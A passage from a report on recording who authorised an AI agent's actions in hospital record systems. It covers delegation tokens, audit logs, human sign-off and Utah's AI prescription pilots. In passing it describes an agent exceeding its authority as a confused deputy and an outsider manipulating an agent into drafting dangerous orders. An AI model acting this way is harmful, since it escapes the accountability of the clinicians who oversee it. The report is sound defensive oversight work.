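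It would also mean that the nurses' agent couldn't order the potassium, so the nurse would have to page a doctor. If her agent could pass the request to the doctors' agent instead, she would again get an order she had no right to place, this time through two agents. Reid and colleagues define the confused deputy problem as an agent without permission asking another agent that has it. They consider language models especially prone to this problem because developers generally don't train them to question the authority behind an instruction. They recommend passing on narrower permissions at each step and checking the authority again before every privileged action. The doctors' agent would therefore have to confirm that a doctor had approved this order, which it can't do from the name of the nurses' agent alone.

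A team's ceiling also stays the same whatever the task. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* acknowledges that an engineering agent summarising a short text file would have the same ceiling as one repairing a live system. A stricter version of the reply is to create a new account for each task and close it afterwards. If the software recorded who started each task, every account could be traced to one requester.

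Creating a new account for each task would be slow in Microsoft's system and would soon fill the directory. A new agent user's mailbox typically takes 10 to 15 minutes to set up, and sometimes up to a day. Deleted accounts also count fully towards the directory's size limit for 30 days. If ten staff each started 20 tasks a day, one ward would have about 6,000 deleted accounts at any time, and 50 such wards would reach the default limit of 300,000 entries. Microsoft's staff considered reusing a pool of accounts but rejected the idea, because one session's leftover permissions and audit history would carry over to the next.

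SpruceID's *Comments on Concept Paper* (2026), a software company's response to the NIST draft on agent identity, suggests a less demanding arrangement. The agent keeps one lasting identity, and the organisation grants it short-lived permissions for each task. The ward agent could have permission for a few minutes to order potassium for bed 12. This would greatly limit the damage from a mistake or an attack. It would prevent the confused deputy problem only if the system based each permission on the rights of the person who made the request, so it would have to identify that person.

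The hospital could number each task, record who started it and include the number in the EHR entry. The pharmacist could then look up the potassium order and find a clinician's name. It would be the nurse's if her message had started a new task, or the attending's if the agent had treated the order as part of the attending's task from that morning.

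## Every action records both the agent and the person

When a hospital numbers its agent's tasks, someone has to check a second set of records to find out who started the task behind the potassium order. Delegation can remove that step. The agent has its own identity, as in the previous design, and whenever it acts for someone, it presents an access token that names both the agent and that person. If the EHR copies both names into its log, the pharmacist can read them in one entry.

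### The case for two names

The OpenID Foundation, which maintains a widely used login standard, published a detailed argument for this design in its October 2025 paper, *Identity Management for Agentic AI*. Like Zitadel, the paper objects to logs that record an agent's call as the user's own. It proposes that agents prove what a user has allowed them to do while remaining identifiable as agents.

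Delegation combines the main advantages of the other two designs. It keeps the agent's orders distinct from the resident's, as a separate account does. The EHR can still apply a person's own access limits, and the pharmacist still has someone to phone, as with a borrowed login. The hospital can also withdraw the attending's permission without stopping the agent for everyone else.

Casper and Mindermann (2026) come to the same view in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. They are lead writers of the report, which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its companion report on agents makes "traceable identity" one of ten principles, meaning that an investigator can trace each action to a particular agent, the person it represented and the permission it held. An agent's credentials should have a limited purpose and lifetime, and the agent should not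 be able to transfer them. Casper and Mindermann write that recent research has converged on delegated authority, but they cite the OpenID paper among their support for this, so the two sources are not independent. Both arguments rest on how the technology works, not on a trial in which hospitals or businesses that adopted delegation traced more actions correctly.

The term "on-behalf-of" can mislead buyers because it has more than one meaning. In the OpenID paper, an "on-behalf-of" token has to identify both the user and the agent. In the database system described earlier, Microsoft's On-Behalf-Of flow passed on the employee's identity under a permission called "user_impersonation". A hospital should therefore ask a vendor whether its tokens identify the user, the agent or both, whatever the vendor calls the method.

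### Exchanging two tokens for one

The usual way to produce a token with two names is token exchange, an extension of OAuth set out by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *RFC 8693*. On the ward, it could work like this:

1. The attending signs in to the program used for messaging the agent. The hospital's login server issues a token whose "sub" field, short for subject, contains the attending's name. A field called "may_act" can state that the ward agent is allowed to act for the attending.
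2. The agent's software proves its own identity to the login server and receives a second token, with the agent's name in "sub".
3. The software sends both tokens back to the login server. It labels the attending's as the subject token and the agent's as the actor token, and states which system it wants to use and what it wants to do there.
4. The login server validates both tokens and checks that its policy and the "may_act" field permit the arrangement. It then issues a third token.
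5. The software sends the third token to the EHR with the order.

Simplified, the third token might look like this:

```
{
  "iss":   "hospital-login",
  "aud":   "hospital-ehr",
  "exp":   "02:19",
  "scope": "order-potassium",
  "sub":   "attending",
  "act":   { "sub": "ward-agent" }
}
```

The first three fields give the issuer, the system that should accept the token, and the time it expires. In a real token, that time would be a number of seconds. The "scope" field lists what the holder may do. The "sub" field identifies the attending as the person represented, and "act", short for actor, identifies the agent doing the work.

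Without the last line, this would be an impersonation token. Jones and colleagues define impersonation as one party receiving another's rights and becoming "indistinguishable" from that party within the limits of the token. Under delegation, the agent keeps its own identity, and everyone understands that it represents someone else. Software that sends only the user's token can get an impersonation token but not a delegation token. Even if it also sends the agent's token, the result may not name both parties, because that depends on the login server's policy.

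The OpenID paper also allows a token to identify the agent in the "azp" field, which contains an application's ID. As with the Epic plugin, one application may run many agents, so "act" can be more precise. But even "act" may not identify enough, because the name "ward-agent" would stay the same if the hospital replaced the language model behind the agent. The OpenID paper suggests adding the model and its version to an agent's identity. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes also tying the identity cryptographically to the model itself, so that nobody could swap the model unnoticed. A version number in the log would probably be enough for the pharmacist's purposes.

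The new entry for bed 12 would look something like this:

```
02:14 | person: attending | agent: ward-agent | action: create order
      | item: potassium, IV | patient: bed 12
```

The pharmacist now knows that an agent placed the order and which doctor's authority it used. The resident who left a session open is not involved. But the attending may be asleep and may not have seen the laboratory result, so the pharmacist may still need the agent's own record of what it did. Token exchange doesn't control what the EHR logs, so an EHR could check both names, accept the order and save only one of them.

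A valid token proves only that the login server accepted a token in the attending's name, so the attending may not have asked for this order.

### Three limits on what the agent may do

With two names in the token, the EHR has two sets of rights to consider. The safe rule is to allow an action only if the person may do it, the agent may do it, and the person's grant to the agent covers it. In mathematical terms, the agent's effective rights are the intersection of three sets:

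```
effective rights = person's rights ∩ agent's rights ∩ grant
```

Suppose the ward agent has all six of the rights its ten users hold between them, and the hospital removes its right to record observations because it wants nurses to do that themselves. The attending then asks the agent to manage a patient's potassium level and grants it permission to read notes and order drugs.

| Right | Attending has it | Agent has it | Grant covers it | Agent may use it |
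|---|---|---|---|---|
| See the bed list | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Read notes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Record observations | Yes | No | No | No |
| Order drugs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Verify drug orders | No | Yes | No | No |
| Edit billing codes | No | Yes | No | No |

If the nurse made the same request under her own name, the agent could read notes but not order drugs, because she can't order them herself. This is how delegation deals with the confused deputy problem. Even if the agent kept all six rights, its ten users would have 32 rights between them, not 60, when working through it, the same as without it.

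The token alone does not enforce this rule. Jones and colleagues provide fields for the person, the agent and the scope, but leave the policy to each organisation. An EHR that checked only the attending's rights would let the agent do anything in the scope that the attending could do. If it checked only the agent's rights, the confused deputy problem would return, even though the token names both the person and the agent. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026), a design for enforcing rules while agents run, includes "authority intersection" among its protections for multi-agent systems, to stop authority from growing as agents pass work to each other.

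The grant can easily be too wide. A request can list several permissions and several target systems, and the resulting token then covers every permission at every system. If the agent asks for "read" and "order" at the EHR and the pharmacy system, it can do both in both, though it may have needed only to read in one and order in the other. Requesting a separate token for each system avoids this. The available permissions may also be too coarse. The attending might say "keep the potassium up, but don't touch anything else", while the EHR has only one ordering permission, which covers every drug.

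*Identity Management for Agentic AI* suggests using AI to translate such instructions into precise access rules, which ordinary software would then enforce. The rules would limit what an agent could do if it later misread the instruction. But the translation could also be wrong, so someone would have to check the rules before they took effect.

### A grant that lasts until morning

The token from the attending's login the previous morning would probably have expired by the time the potassium fell at 2.10 a.m. To avoid this problem, the login server can issue a refresh token, which lets the software obtain new access tokens after the user has gone. Jones and colleagues say that servers typically don't issue a refresh token when exchanging one temporary token for another, but can if the work has to continue without the user.

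The hospital then has to decide how long the attending's authority should last. A grant limited to potassium for bed 12 until 8 a.m. seems reasonable, but one with no end date could still be in use after the attending hands the patient to a colleague. Casper and Mindermann advise organisations to decide in advance whether credentials expire, transfer or need a new authorisation when an agent keeps running after the session that started it ends.

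Alternatively, the agent could ask a doctor on duty for approval. The OpenID Foundation has a standard for this, Client Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA). The agent's software sends a request to the login server, which sends a prompt to the doctor's registered phone. The prompt can include a short message about the action. If the doctor approves, the server issues the token. The "sub" field would then identify the doctor who answered at 2.12, so the pharmacist could ring someone who was awake.

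*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a review of standards and technology for identifying agents, objects that CIBA cannot keep up with the number of actions autonomous agents take. The OpenID paper similarly warns that people who receive too many prompts will approve them by reflex. Neither problem arises with one potassium order a night, but both could if the agent sent a prompt for every chart it opened.

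Withdrawing a grant is harder than giving one, because a token exchange creates no lasting link between the old tokens and the new one. If the hospital cancels the attending's original token at midnight, a token that the agent obtained from it at 11.55 may keep working until it expires. Short lifetimes limit the damage. One example in *RFC 8693* uses a token that lasts a minute, and another uses one that lasts an hour. The hospital could also have its login server notify the EHR of cancellations through a protocol such as the OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework, but both systems would have to support it.

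### Putting both names in the chart

Tokens expire but charts last for years, so the names of the agent and the person also have to go into the medical record. Hospitals increasingly exchange records using FHIR, a standard from the health-data body HL7 that divides a record into "resources", each with set fields. The relevant resources here are MedicationRequest, which holds the drug order; Provenance, which holds the history of a piece of data; and AuditEvent, which holds a security log entry.

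FHIR uses "agent" and "requester" differently from this report. In FHIR, an "agent" is any participant in an event, including a person. A drug order's "requester" is whoever initiated it and is responsible for putting it into effect. In the potassium case, that is the attending, whose authority the AI agent used. The nurse is a requester only in this report's sense of someone whose message may have started the action.

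| Role | FHIR field | Potassium case |
|---|---|---|
| Person responsible for the order | MedicationRequest.requester | The attending |
| Program that did the work | Provenance.agent.who | The ward agent, listed as a device |
| Person the program represented | Provenance.agent.onBehalfOf | The attending |
| Participants in the logged event | AuditEvent.agent.who | The ward agent and the attending |
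| Participant who initiated the event | AuditEvent.agent.requestor, a yes-or-no field | Yes for the attending, no for the agent |
| Organisation answerable for the program | Device.owner | The hospital |

The name in the token's "sub" field can go into "requester" and "onBehalfOf", and the name in "act" can go into "who". An AuditEvent entry can list both participants and mark which one initiated the event, but it has no "onBehalfOf" field, so the Provenance record is needed to show that one was representing the other.

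FHIR fits the remaining roles less well. In release 4, which US hospitals commonly use, a drug order has a "recorder" field for someone who enters an order for a colleague, for instance after a telephone call. An agent does much the same job, but the field accepts only health professionals. Device.owner accepts only an organisation, not a person, so the hospital has to keep the clinical software manager's name elsewhere. The nurse can appear as a further participant in the Provenance record if the agent's software includes her. The hospital still has to get its EHR vendor to fill in the FHIR fields.

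### When one agent calls another

So far, the ward agent has placed the order itself. Suppose instead that it asks a pharmacy agent to choose the product and dose, and the pharmacy agent places the order. The pharmacy agent's software takes the token it received from the ward agent, adds its own and carries out another exchange. The relevant part of the new token could look like this:

```
"sub": "attending",
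"act": {
  "sub": "pharmacy-agent",
  "act": { "sub": "ward-agent" }
}
```

The outermost "act" field identifies the current actor, and any "act" field nested inside it identifies an earlier one, so the first agent in the chain is always the innermost. The attending stays in "sub" throughout. Jones and colleagues show how a login server can write this history, but they do not require it to do so. A server could keep only the latest actor, omit the ward agent, and still produce a valid token.

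When the receiving system decides whether to allow an action, it must consider only the top-level fields and the current actor. Earlier actors in the history are "informational only". In this case, the EHR may consider the attending's rights, the pharmacy agent's rights and the scope, but it must ignore the ward agent. This rule keeps access decisions simple, and it is probably sensible for systems that cannot check for themselves what happened earlier in a chain.

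It also leaves a gap in the intersection rule. Suppose the hospital allows the pharmacy agent to order drugs but not the ward agent. If the ward agent passes a potassium order to the pharmacy agent, the EHR checks that the doctor and the pharmacy agent may both order potassium, and accepts the call. The ward agent has then obtained an order it could not have placed itself. To prevent this, the login server has to narrow the scope at each exchange, which engineers call scope attenuation, so that the pharmacy agent never receives a permission the ward agent did not have. The EHR can't check afterwards whether the scope was narrowed, because the nested fields identify the earlier agents without listing what each was allowed to do.

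Token exchange needs a call to the login server at every step, which takes time but lets the hospital apply its policy in one place. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* describes an alternative for looser networks. With token formats called Macaroons and Biscuits, an agent can add restrictions to its own token and hand the result to another agent without contacting the issuer. This is quicker, but there is no clear way to cancel all the copies at once. Limiting how many times each token can be used partly addresses this. For agents inside one hospital, the central server seems better, since avoiding a short delay matters less than being able to stop a faulty agent.

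The history is still useful in an investigation. If the hospital discovered that an outsider had been giving the ward agent false instructions, it could search for every order with that agent anywhere in the chain, including orders that other agents placed.

### Proof several steps down

In April 2026, Otsuka and colleagues concluded that no deployed protocol can prove cryptographically which person authorised which agent to take a particular action at the third or fourth step of a chain. They reviewed about 80 sources, including standards, research papers and industry reports, but did not test working systems, so a company could have solved the problem privately.

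The nested token would still show the attending's name at the fourth step, but neither the attending nor the agents have signed anything. The login server can sign the token, and the EHR can check that signature. The EHR then has to trust the server's record that the attending's authority passed through the ward agent to the pharmacy agent. It has no separate proof that the attending authorised the pharmacy agent, or that the ward agent passed on the task it received. Otsuka and colleagues want each agent to sign for both the party that assigned it the work and the party it hands the work to, but they describe proposals of this kind as not yet ready for production.

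Inside one hospital, relying on the login server may be enough, because the hospital runs the server and can examine its records if it suspects tampering. The problem is more serious when a chain crosses between organisations. If the hospital's agent asks an insurer's agent to approve a scan, the insurer has to decide whether to accept the hospital's login server, and the two organisations may use different terms for permissions. Otsuka and colleagues found no standard to ensure that the organisations' logs would be compatible.

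The OpenID paper draws a similar boundary. It describes existing OAuth methods as good enough for agents that work within one organisation while the user is present, but predicts problems with agents that cross organisations, work after the user has left or serve several users at once. The ward agent stays within one hospital, but it works overnight and for ten people, so it is one of the difficult cases.

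Few organisations seem close to solving even the simpler problems. Otsuka and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the software company Gravitee in which 24.4% of organisations said they could see all communication between their agents. Only 21.9% treated agents as having their own identities, and 45.6% relied on shared keys.

### Measuring a broken chain

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proposes two measures a hospital can use to check how well its records preserve these chains. Both start from the true chain of responsibility behind each relevant action, listed from whatever carried out the action back to the person who started it. An auditor then follows the chain through the records until the first missing name.

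```
completeness = actions whose whole chain is recovered / all relevant actions
depth        = total number of names recovered / all relevant actions
```

Names count towards depth only up to the first missing one. If the second name is missing, the auditor gets no credit for the third or fourth.

Suppose the potassium request passes from the attending to the ward agent, then to the pharmacy agent, and finally to an old system that controls the drug cabinet. The old system can't read tokens with two names, so a gateway in front of it accepts the modern token and substitutes a simple key. The OpenID paper suggests this way of connecting older software. The gateway passes on the two agents' names as program names, but the cabinet system has nowhere to store a person's name.

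The auditor, starting from the cabinet system, recovers three of the four names. The table compares this record with a complete one and with one that is missing the pharmacy agent instead.

| Names in the record | Completeness | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| Cabinet system, pharmacy agent, ward agent, attending | 1 | 4 |
| Cabinet system, pharmacy agent, ward agent | 0 | 3 |
| Cabinet system, ward agent, attending | 0 | 1 |

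The last two rows show a weakness in the depth measure. The pharmacist would much rather have the third record, because it includes a doctor she can ring, yet it scores 1 and the second record scores 3. An average can also hide orders that have no person attached. If eight of ten orders have complete chains of four names and two go through the old cabinet system, completeness is 8 ÷ 10, or 0.8, while depth is (8 × 4 + 2 × 3) ÷ 10, or 3.8 out of 4. That depth sounds excellent, but one order in five has no person attached. A hospital that wants to know whom to call should report completeness and separately count the actions that have a person's name.

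The repair in this case is fairly simple. The gateway had the attending's name before it substituted the key, so it could save both names with an order number that the cabinet system also keeps. If nobody saves the name, no later analysis can recover it. Nian and colleagues tested a method that embeds faint statistical signals in the text each agent generates. In groups of four to six agents, it attributed between 82% and 87% of the text to the right agent without ordinary logs. But the method identifies the agent that wrote the text, and the pharmacist is looking for the person behind that agent.

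Recording more doesn't have to slow the agent down noticeably. Nian and colleagues also report on a checkpoint that examines each tool call before it runs and writes a signed, tamper-resistant record. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, whereas a language model typically takes at least a second to respond. They developed the checkpoint themselves, so an independent test would be useful. Its records covered only the immediate actor and the session, not the full chain back to a person, so they could still lack the attending physician's name.

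### Where the standards stand

*RFC 8693* is a published standard that hospitals can use now. Work continues on how different vendors should apply it to agents, much of it at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which published the standard. Anyone can submit a draft, and drafts lapse after six months unless renewed, so a draft's existence is weak evidence that vendors will adopt it.

*OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), one such draft, addresses the lack of a common way to use the existing "act" field across different kinds of token, or to state whether an actor is a person, an ordinary program or an AI agent. Until vendors agree on that, an EHR might receive the same delegation in two forms and recognise only one. The draft dates from April 2026 and was due to expire on 1 November.

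A broader draft, AIMS, combines existing standards into one architecture for agents. It requires audit trails, as well as credentials that tie an agent to its human or organisational owner. When Otsuka and colleagues reviewed it, the security section still contained only a placeholder. Another draft covers chains that cross organisations. An agent presents a token from its own organisation and receives one for the other organisation that carries over the original user's identity. This could eventually help with the insurer's approval. In China, a national committee has begun developing standards for agent identifiers, registration and credentials, according to Casper and Mindermann.

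In the United States, the main effort is the NIST project that Booth and colleagues' draft introduced. The project drew more than 600 responses and was still taking comments in November 2026, months after the draft's original deadline. For now, a hospital that buys its agent from one company and its EHR from another has to use its contracts to settle details such as which field will hold the person's name and whether the EHR will save it.

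## The agent prepares and a licensed person signs

Until vendors agree on how to record two names, a hospital can use an older method and have a doctor sign the agent's order. The agent fills in the patient, drug and dose, but the order has no effect until a licensed person approves it. The pharmacy receives the order only after a doctor has accepted it under her own name, whereas in the other three designs the pharmacist uses the record to work out whose authority the agent had.

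### The case for a signature

Medicine has long separated the person who enters an order from the person who authorises it. A scribe may fill in the order screen while the doctor examines the patient, but the doctor's signature authorises the order. An agent can prepare orders in the same way, and the hospital can keep its existing rules about who may sign.

A signature also removes much of the confused deputy problem. The nurse can ask for potassium and the agent can draft the order, but neither gains the right to prescribe, because the draft has no effect until a licensed person signs it. Even if the agent mistakes the nurse's request for the attending's, the authority still comes from whoever signs. This protects only actions that need a signature, so an agent that can read every chart could still show psychiatric notes to the clerk.

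*Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* argues that human oversight is most meaningful before a serious or irreversible action, and less so as a nominal final review. Giving intravenous potassium is one such action, because the drug cannot be withdrawn once it enters the vein.

*From digital servitude to AI residents* (Zhai, 2026) proposes an "AI Resident" that prepares low-risk, routine work for clinicians to review, with links to its sources. It is meant to give clinicians back the attention they lose to repetitive digital work and to deliberately slow them down at high-risk steps. For potassium, for example, the EHR could show the latest laboratory result and block signing until the doctor has opened it.

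### From draft to pharmacy

A prepared order goes through five stages. EHR products differ in what they record, so a hospital should check whether its product records the names in the last column.

| Stage | What happens | Names to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Drafted | The agent fills in the order | The agent, and the person whose message started the draft |
| Held | The order waits in a queue and the pharmacy can't act on it | The doctor whose approval it needs |
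| Reviewed | A doctor opens the draft and may change it | The doctor who opened it and anyone who changed it |
| Signed | A doctor approves the order | The signer |
| Released | The EHR sends the order to the pharmacy | The account that released it, usually the EHR's own |

The FHIR standard can record most of this. A drug order's status can be "draft" before approval and "active" afterwards, its "requester" field can name the doctor who signs, and a Provenance record can list the ward agent as the participant that entered the data.

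None of this helps if the agent can sign for itself, as it may be able to do when it works under the resident's login. It is safer to give the agent its own account, which can create drafts but not sign them. EHRs already limit tasks by job, according to *Are EHR logouts required between clinical staff tasks?*, guidance from the American Medical Association, the largest US doctors' organisation. For example, a scribe's login may not allow clinical tasks. But an employer can also combine two jobs under one login so that staff such as medical assistants don't have to log out between them. An agent with a combined account might draft an order in one role and release it in the other.

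The log should also keep the agent's original draft. If the resident halves the dose before signing and the EHR saves only the final version, nobody can later tell which dose the agent proposed, and the hospital can't count how often doctors correct the agent's drafts.

Drafts can also go out of date. If the agent prepares an order after the 2.10 result and a doctor doesn't sign it until 7.00, another doctor may have treated the patient in the meantime. The draft should expire after a set time, or as soon as a new potassium result arrives.

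### What staff may enter for a physician

US rules generally let people other than physicians prepare orders. The AMA's *Is order entry a physician-only EHR task?* explains that nurses, medical assistants and even staff without credentials may enter orders with a physician's guidance and oversight, as far as state rules allow. Medicare's incentive programmes for EHRs no longer require computerised order entry. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, has dropped its ban on documentation assistants entering orders for physicians.

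The AMA describes two ways to organise the work. In the first, a trained scribe at the physician's side enters any type of order as the physician directs. The scribe then "pends" the order, leaving it for the physician to review and sign. The physician is responsible for the order's accuracy.

In the second, staff place certain orders themselves, such as vaccines, routine screening and simple on-the-spot tests, under a standing order or policy that a medical director has signed. The policy specifies the test or vaccine and the diagnosis code, so staff have little to decide. Depending on the policy, they may sign alone, sign with a physician's countersignature or leave the order pending. The AMA excludes prescription drugs, expensive imaging, referrals and procedures from this route.

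By analogy, an agent could order a routine screening test under a signed policy, but the potassium would have to wait for a doctor.

The ward agent is less like a scribe than it first appears. The AMA says staff-entered orders must not involve medical decision-making, which includes choosing the order, its linked diagnosis and the reason for it. A scribe who types the dose a doctor dictated makes none of these choices, but the ward agent may have made all of them before the resident sees the draft. Defenders of the design can reply that the resident makes the decision when she reviews the draft, which is a good answer if she does review it.

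Federal law is stricter about signatures on prescriptions for controlled drugs, such as opioids. Under rules the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) introduced in 2010, a staff member may enter the details of an electronic prescription, but only the prescriber may sign it. To sign, the prescriber must give two different kinds of proof of identity, such as a password and a device separate from the computer. The prescriber may not lend the device or share the password.

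The DEA also requires the software to record who creates, changes, signs, transmits or deletes a controlled-drug prescription, and when. This record is close to what the pharmacist needs, although the DEA wrote the rule with human staff in mind.

These rules would not cover the order for bed 12, because potassium is not a controlled drug and the DEA's definition of a prescription excludes orders for immediate use on a hospital ward. A hospital could still adopt the same kind of signing for its agents' riskiest drafts.

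### Tools that already prepare orders

The two best-known makers of hospital record software in the United States added order-drafting tools in the same week of February 2026. Awesome Capital's *Major EHR vendors expand AI tools* (2026), a blog repost of a trade-press item, reports that Oracle Health extended its Clinical AI Agent so that, during appointments, it can create orders for laboratory tests, imaging, new and refilled prescriptions, follow-up visits and referrals. Two days later Epic released AI Charting, which listens to the visit and drafts the clinician's note and suggested orders in real time.

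A "suggested" order sounds like a draft, but a "created" one could be a draft or a live order. A hospital can find out which in testing by having the tool create an order and checking whether it reaches the pharmacy's queue before anyone signs it.

Other tools in use do more than prepare work for a person to sign. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* reports that some agents submit requests for insurers' approval without anyone triggering them, and that some inbox tools can be set up to send replies to patients. A hospital may therefore have a signature on every drug order while its agents do other work that no one signs.

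The Health Sector Coordinating Council, a US industry body that works on the security of the health system, published the *AI Third Party Risk Guide* in 2026. In a checklist for assessing threats from AI products, the council advises that "AI should recommend, not execute, medication changes or order modifications". It also tells hospitals to require confirmation for sensitive operations and to give each agent a unique identity with documented limits. It warns that an agent with excessive permissions in the EHR is equivalent to a compromised insider.

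This is security advice, and the council doesn't cite a trial in which signatures prevented harm. But it considers that an attacker might take over the agent. An outsider who tricked the ward agent into drafting a dangerous order would still need a doctor's signature. The council also recommends tracking how often users override an AI product, which a hospital can do only if it keeps the original drafts.

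### Five levels of autonomy

Liu and Liu (2026) divide clinical AI into five levels in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*. The examples here apply those levels to the ward.

| Level | Name | Ward example |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | The agent shows the latest potassium result |
| A1 | Advisory decision support | It suggests giving potassium |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | It prepares the order and a doctor approves it |
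| A3 | Bounded delegated action | It places the order itself, within limits the hospital has set |
| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | It manages the patient's potassium for days and adapts its approach |

A prepared order belongs at A2. Unlike at A1, the agent produces something the EHR can carry out, so Liu and Liu require explicit, informed approval of each case before release. At A3, a doctor or committee has approved a type of action in advance, and nobody has to review the individual patient's case before the agent acts. Liu and Liu call the step from A2 to A3 the "delegation boundary", meaning delegation of the decision. An agent whose token correctly carries two names could work at either level.

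A level applies to one task and action in a particular workflow, so a single agent can work at several levels. For example, an agent could monitor a patient's potassium overnight on its own but would need approval before ordering potassium. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology* recommends a similar split for kidney care. An agent could monitor laboratory values and spot missing tests automatically, but a clinician would need to confirm actions with more serious consequences.

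For any system above A2, Liu and Liu want a written "scope of practice" that states what the system may do and under what conditions. They also want a safety case that ties the system's authority to evidence from the place where it works. If the conditions are no longer met, the hospital should reduce or suspend that authority. For instance, the ward agent might drop from A3 to A2 whenever the laboratory feed goes down.

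*A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* also treats the move from advice to delegated execution as the critical change. Both are conceptual proposals, so their agreement doesn't show that A3 is unsafe or that A2 is safe. Liu and Liu call for tests of whether different assessors would put the same system at the same level. An investigator can still use their scheme to ask which level the agent was supposed to be working at when it placed the order.

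### What signing everything costs

The main objection to this design is that requiring a signature on every action removes much of the reason for having an agent. Suppose a doctor needs 40 seconds to write a routine order and 30 seconds to check one properly, and the agent drafts 60 orders a day for her. If she checks them all, she saves 10 seconds on each, or ten minutes a day. If she signs each after a two-second glance, she saves 38 minutes, but 28 of those come from skipping the checks. These figures are invented, but the problem arises whenever checking an order takes nearly as long as writing it.

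Some clinicians would like agents to do more than prepare drafts. In the interview study *Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work*, a nurse expected that a system coordinating the next steps automatically would remove a lot of organisational work, but still wanted to know what it had done. The nurse was asking for a good record rather than a chance to approve each step. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that Adam Oskowitz, co-founder of the AI health company Doctronic, envisions doctors managing thousands more patients each by handing over routine tasks, including ordering tests and analysing the results. Doctors could hardly do that if they had to sign every order.

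Waiting for a signature can also harm patients. If the resident is busy with an emergency, the draft for bed 12 sits in a queue while the patient's potassium stays low.

The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model law from an advocacy group, draws on medical tradition to argue against requiring a licensed person's signature. It argues that AI can advance through supervised practice, as nurse practitioners and physician assistants did. It would also require a supermajority vote for any rule that restricts what AI may do. The comparison has some force, since medicine does give people more independence as they prove themselves. But nurse practitioners can lose their licence, and they can explain a decision to the pharmacist over the phone. The AMA also accepts that agents could gain authority, but its new framework requires AI to earn clinical authority through evidence,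 according to Bruce (2026), in *AMA*.

The objection is strongest for frequent, low-risk actions that are easy to reverse, such as booking a follow-up visit. It is much weaker for intravenous potassium, where avoiding a wrong dose is well worth a minute of a doctor's time.

### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah is letting companies test AI systems that may eventually renew prescriptions without a doctor checking each one. *Who renews your prescription?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) describes the best-known pilot, run by Doctronic, which opened to patients in January 2026. A patient picks one of about 190 medicines, answers some questions and pays $4. Doctronic's physicians review the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before the prescription goes to a pharmacy, and the next 1,000 after it does. After that, the system involves a clinician only when its own rules require it. It can't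 start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled drug.

In July 2026, doctors were still reviewing every refill, ABC News reported, though Doctronic expected to automate them fully soon. Up to September, the AI had completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests, according to company data that journalists obtained. Doctronic reports 97% agreement with doctors and no adverse events. But in 13 reviewed renewals with safety concerns, both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI. So far, these figures mostly describe a supervised system, so they are limited evidence of how it would perform without supervision.

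A second company, Legion Health, has permission to renew some psychiatric prescriptions. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* reports that the AI must agree with the reviewing clinician in more than 98% of the first 250 cases, which allows at most four disagreements, and then in more than 99% of the next 1,000.

Targets like these can reveal common errors but may miss rare ones. If one renewal in 1,000 contained a dangerous mistake, there would be about a 78% chance (0.999²⁵⁰) of finding none in the first 250 cases, and about a 29% chance of finding none in all 1,250. The state limits this risk by restricting which drugs are eligible and requiring the AI to hand difficult cases to a person.

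The name on the prescription is the most important detail for attribution. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that every refill carries the name of a licensed physician, who has approved it either directly or through a protocol set for the AI. The pharmacist sees a physician's name whether that physician looked at the request, as can happen in the first phase, or has never heard of the patient, as can happen in the second. Each company must give pharmacists a direct line to a licensed professional it employs, but that person may have to look up the case first.

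A draft Utah law would classify clinical AI systems by how a licensed provider is involved in their decisions. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) reports that the text, published on 24 November for the 2027 session, defines three classes. An "assistive" system takes no clinical action without a licensed provider's decision. A "directive" system follows a written protocol and can act before a provider has looked at the case. An "integrated autonomous" system makes diagnoses, gives treatment or writes prescriptions with no meaningful review. A review would count as meaningful only if a provider assesses the specific output for the specific patient before it reaches that patient, and can change or reject it. Checking a sample, checking afterwards, or letting the output go ahead unless someone objects would not be enough.

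The same distinction belongs in the record. A prescription could include a note next to the physician's name showing whether that person reviewed the case or approved only the protocol.

### The log for bed 12

On the ward, the agent has its own account, which can draft orders but not sign them. After the nurse's message, it prepares the potassium order and pages the resident. The log might read:

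```
02:14 | drafted  | agent: ward-agent | asked by: nurse
      | item: potassium, IV | patient: bed 12
02:14 | held     | waiting for: resident
02:21 | opened   | user: resident
02:22 | signed   | user: resident | approval: this case
02:22 | released | sent to: pharmacy
```

The pharmacist can now ring a doctor who, according to the log, opened the order a minute before signing it. The log also shows that an agent prepared the draft and that the nurse had asked for help. If the hospital had moved the agent up to A3, the entry would be shorter:

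```
02:14 | released | agent: ward-agent | prescriber: attending
      | approval: protocol | item: potassium, IV | patient: bed 12
```

This order reaches the pharmacy eight minutes sooner. It carries the name of a doctor who approved a protocol and may be asleep when the order is sent. Without the approval field, the pharmacist could easily assume the attending had checked the dose.

The first log is more reassuring, but only if the resident signed the draft herself. She had left her session open on the ward computer earlier that night, and the draft was waiting in her queue. If the EHR didn't ask for a second proof of identity, the nurse could have opened the draft and signed it in the resident's name, and the log would look the same.

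## Do people keep to one login each?

The nurse could have signed under the resident's name only because the resident had left a session open and unattended. If that rarely happens, a hospital can treat it as an accident. But all four designs depend on a person's login at some point. Even when an agent has its own account, the recorded sender of a message to it is usually whoever was logged in to the messaging program.

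Studies from Israel, the United States, the Netherlands and England all describe clinicians working under each other's logins. The studies explain well why this happens, but their evidence on how often it happens is much weaker.

### Three in four had received a colleague's login

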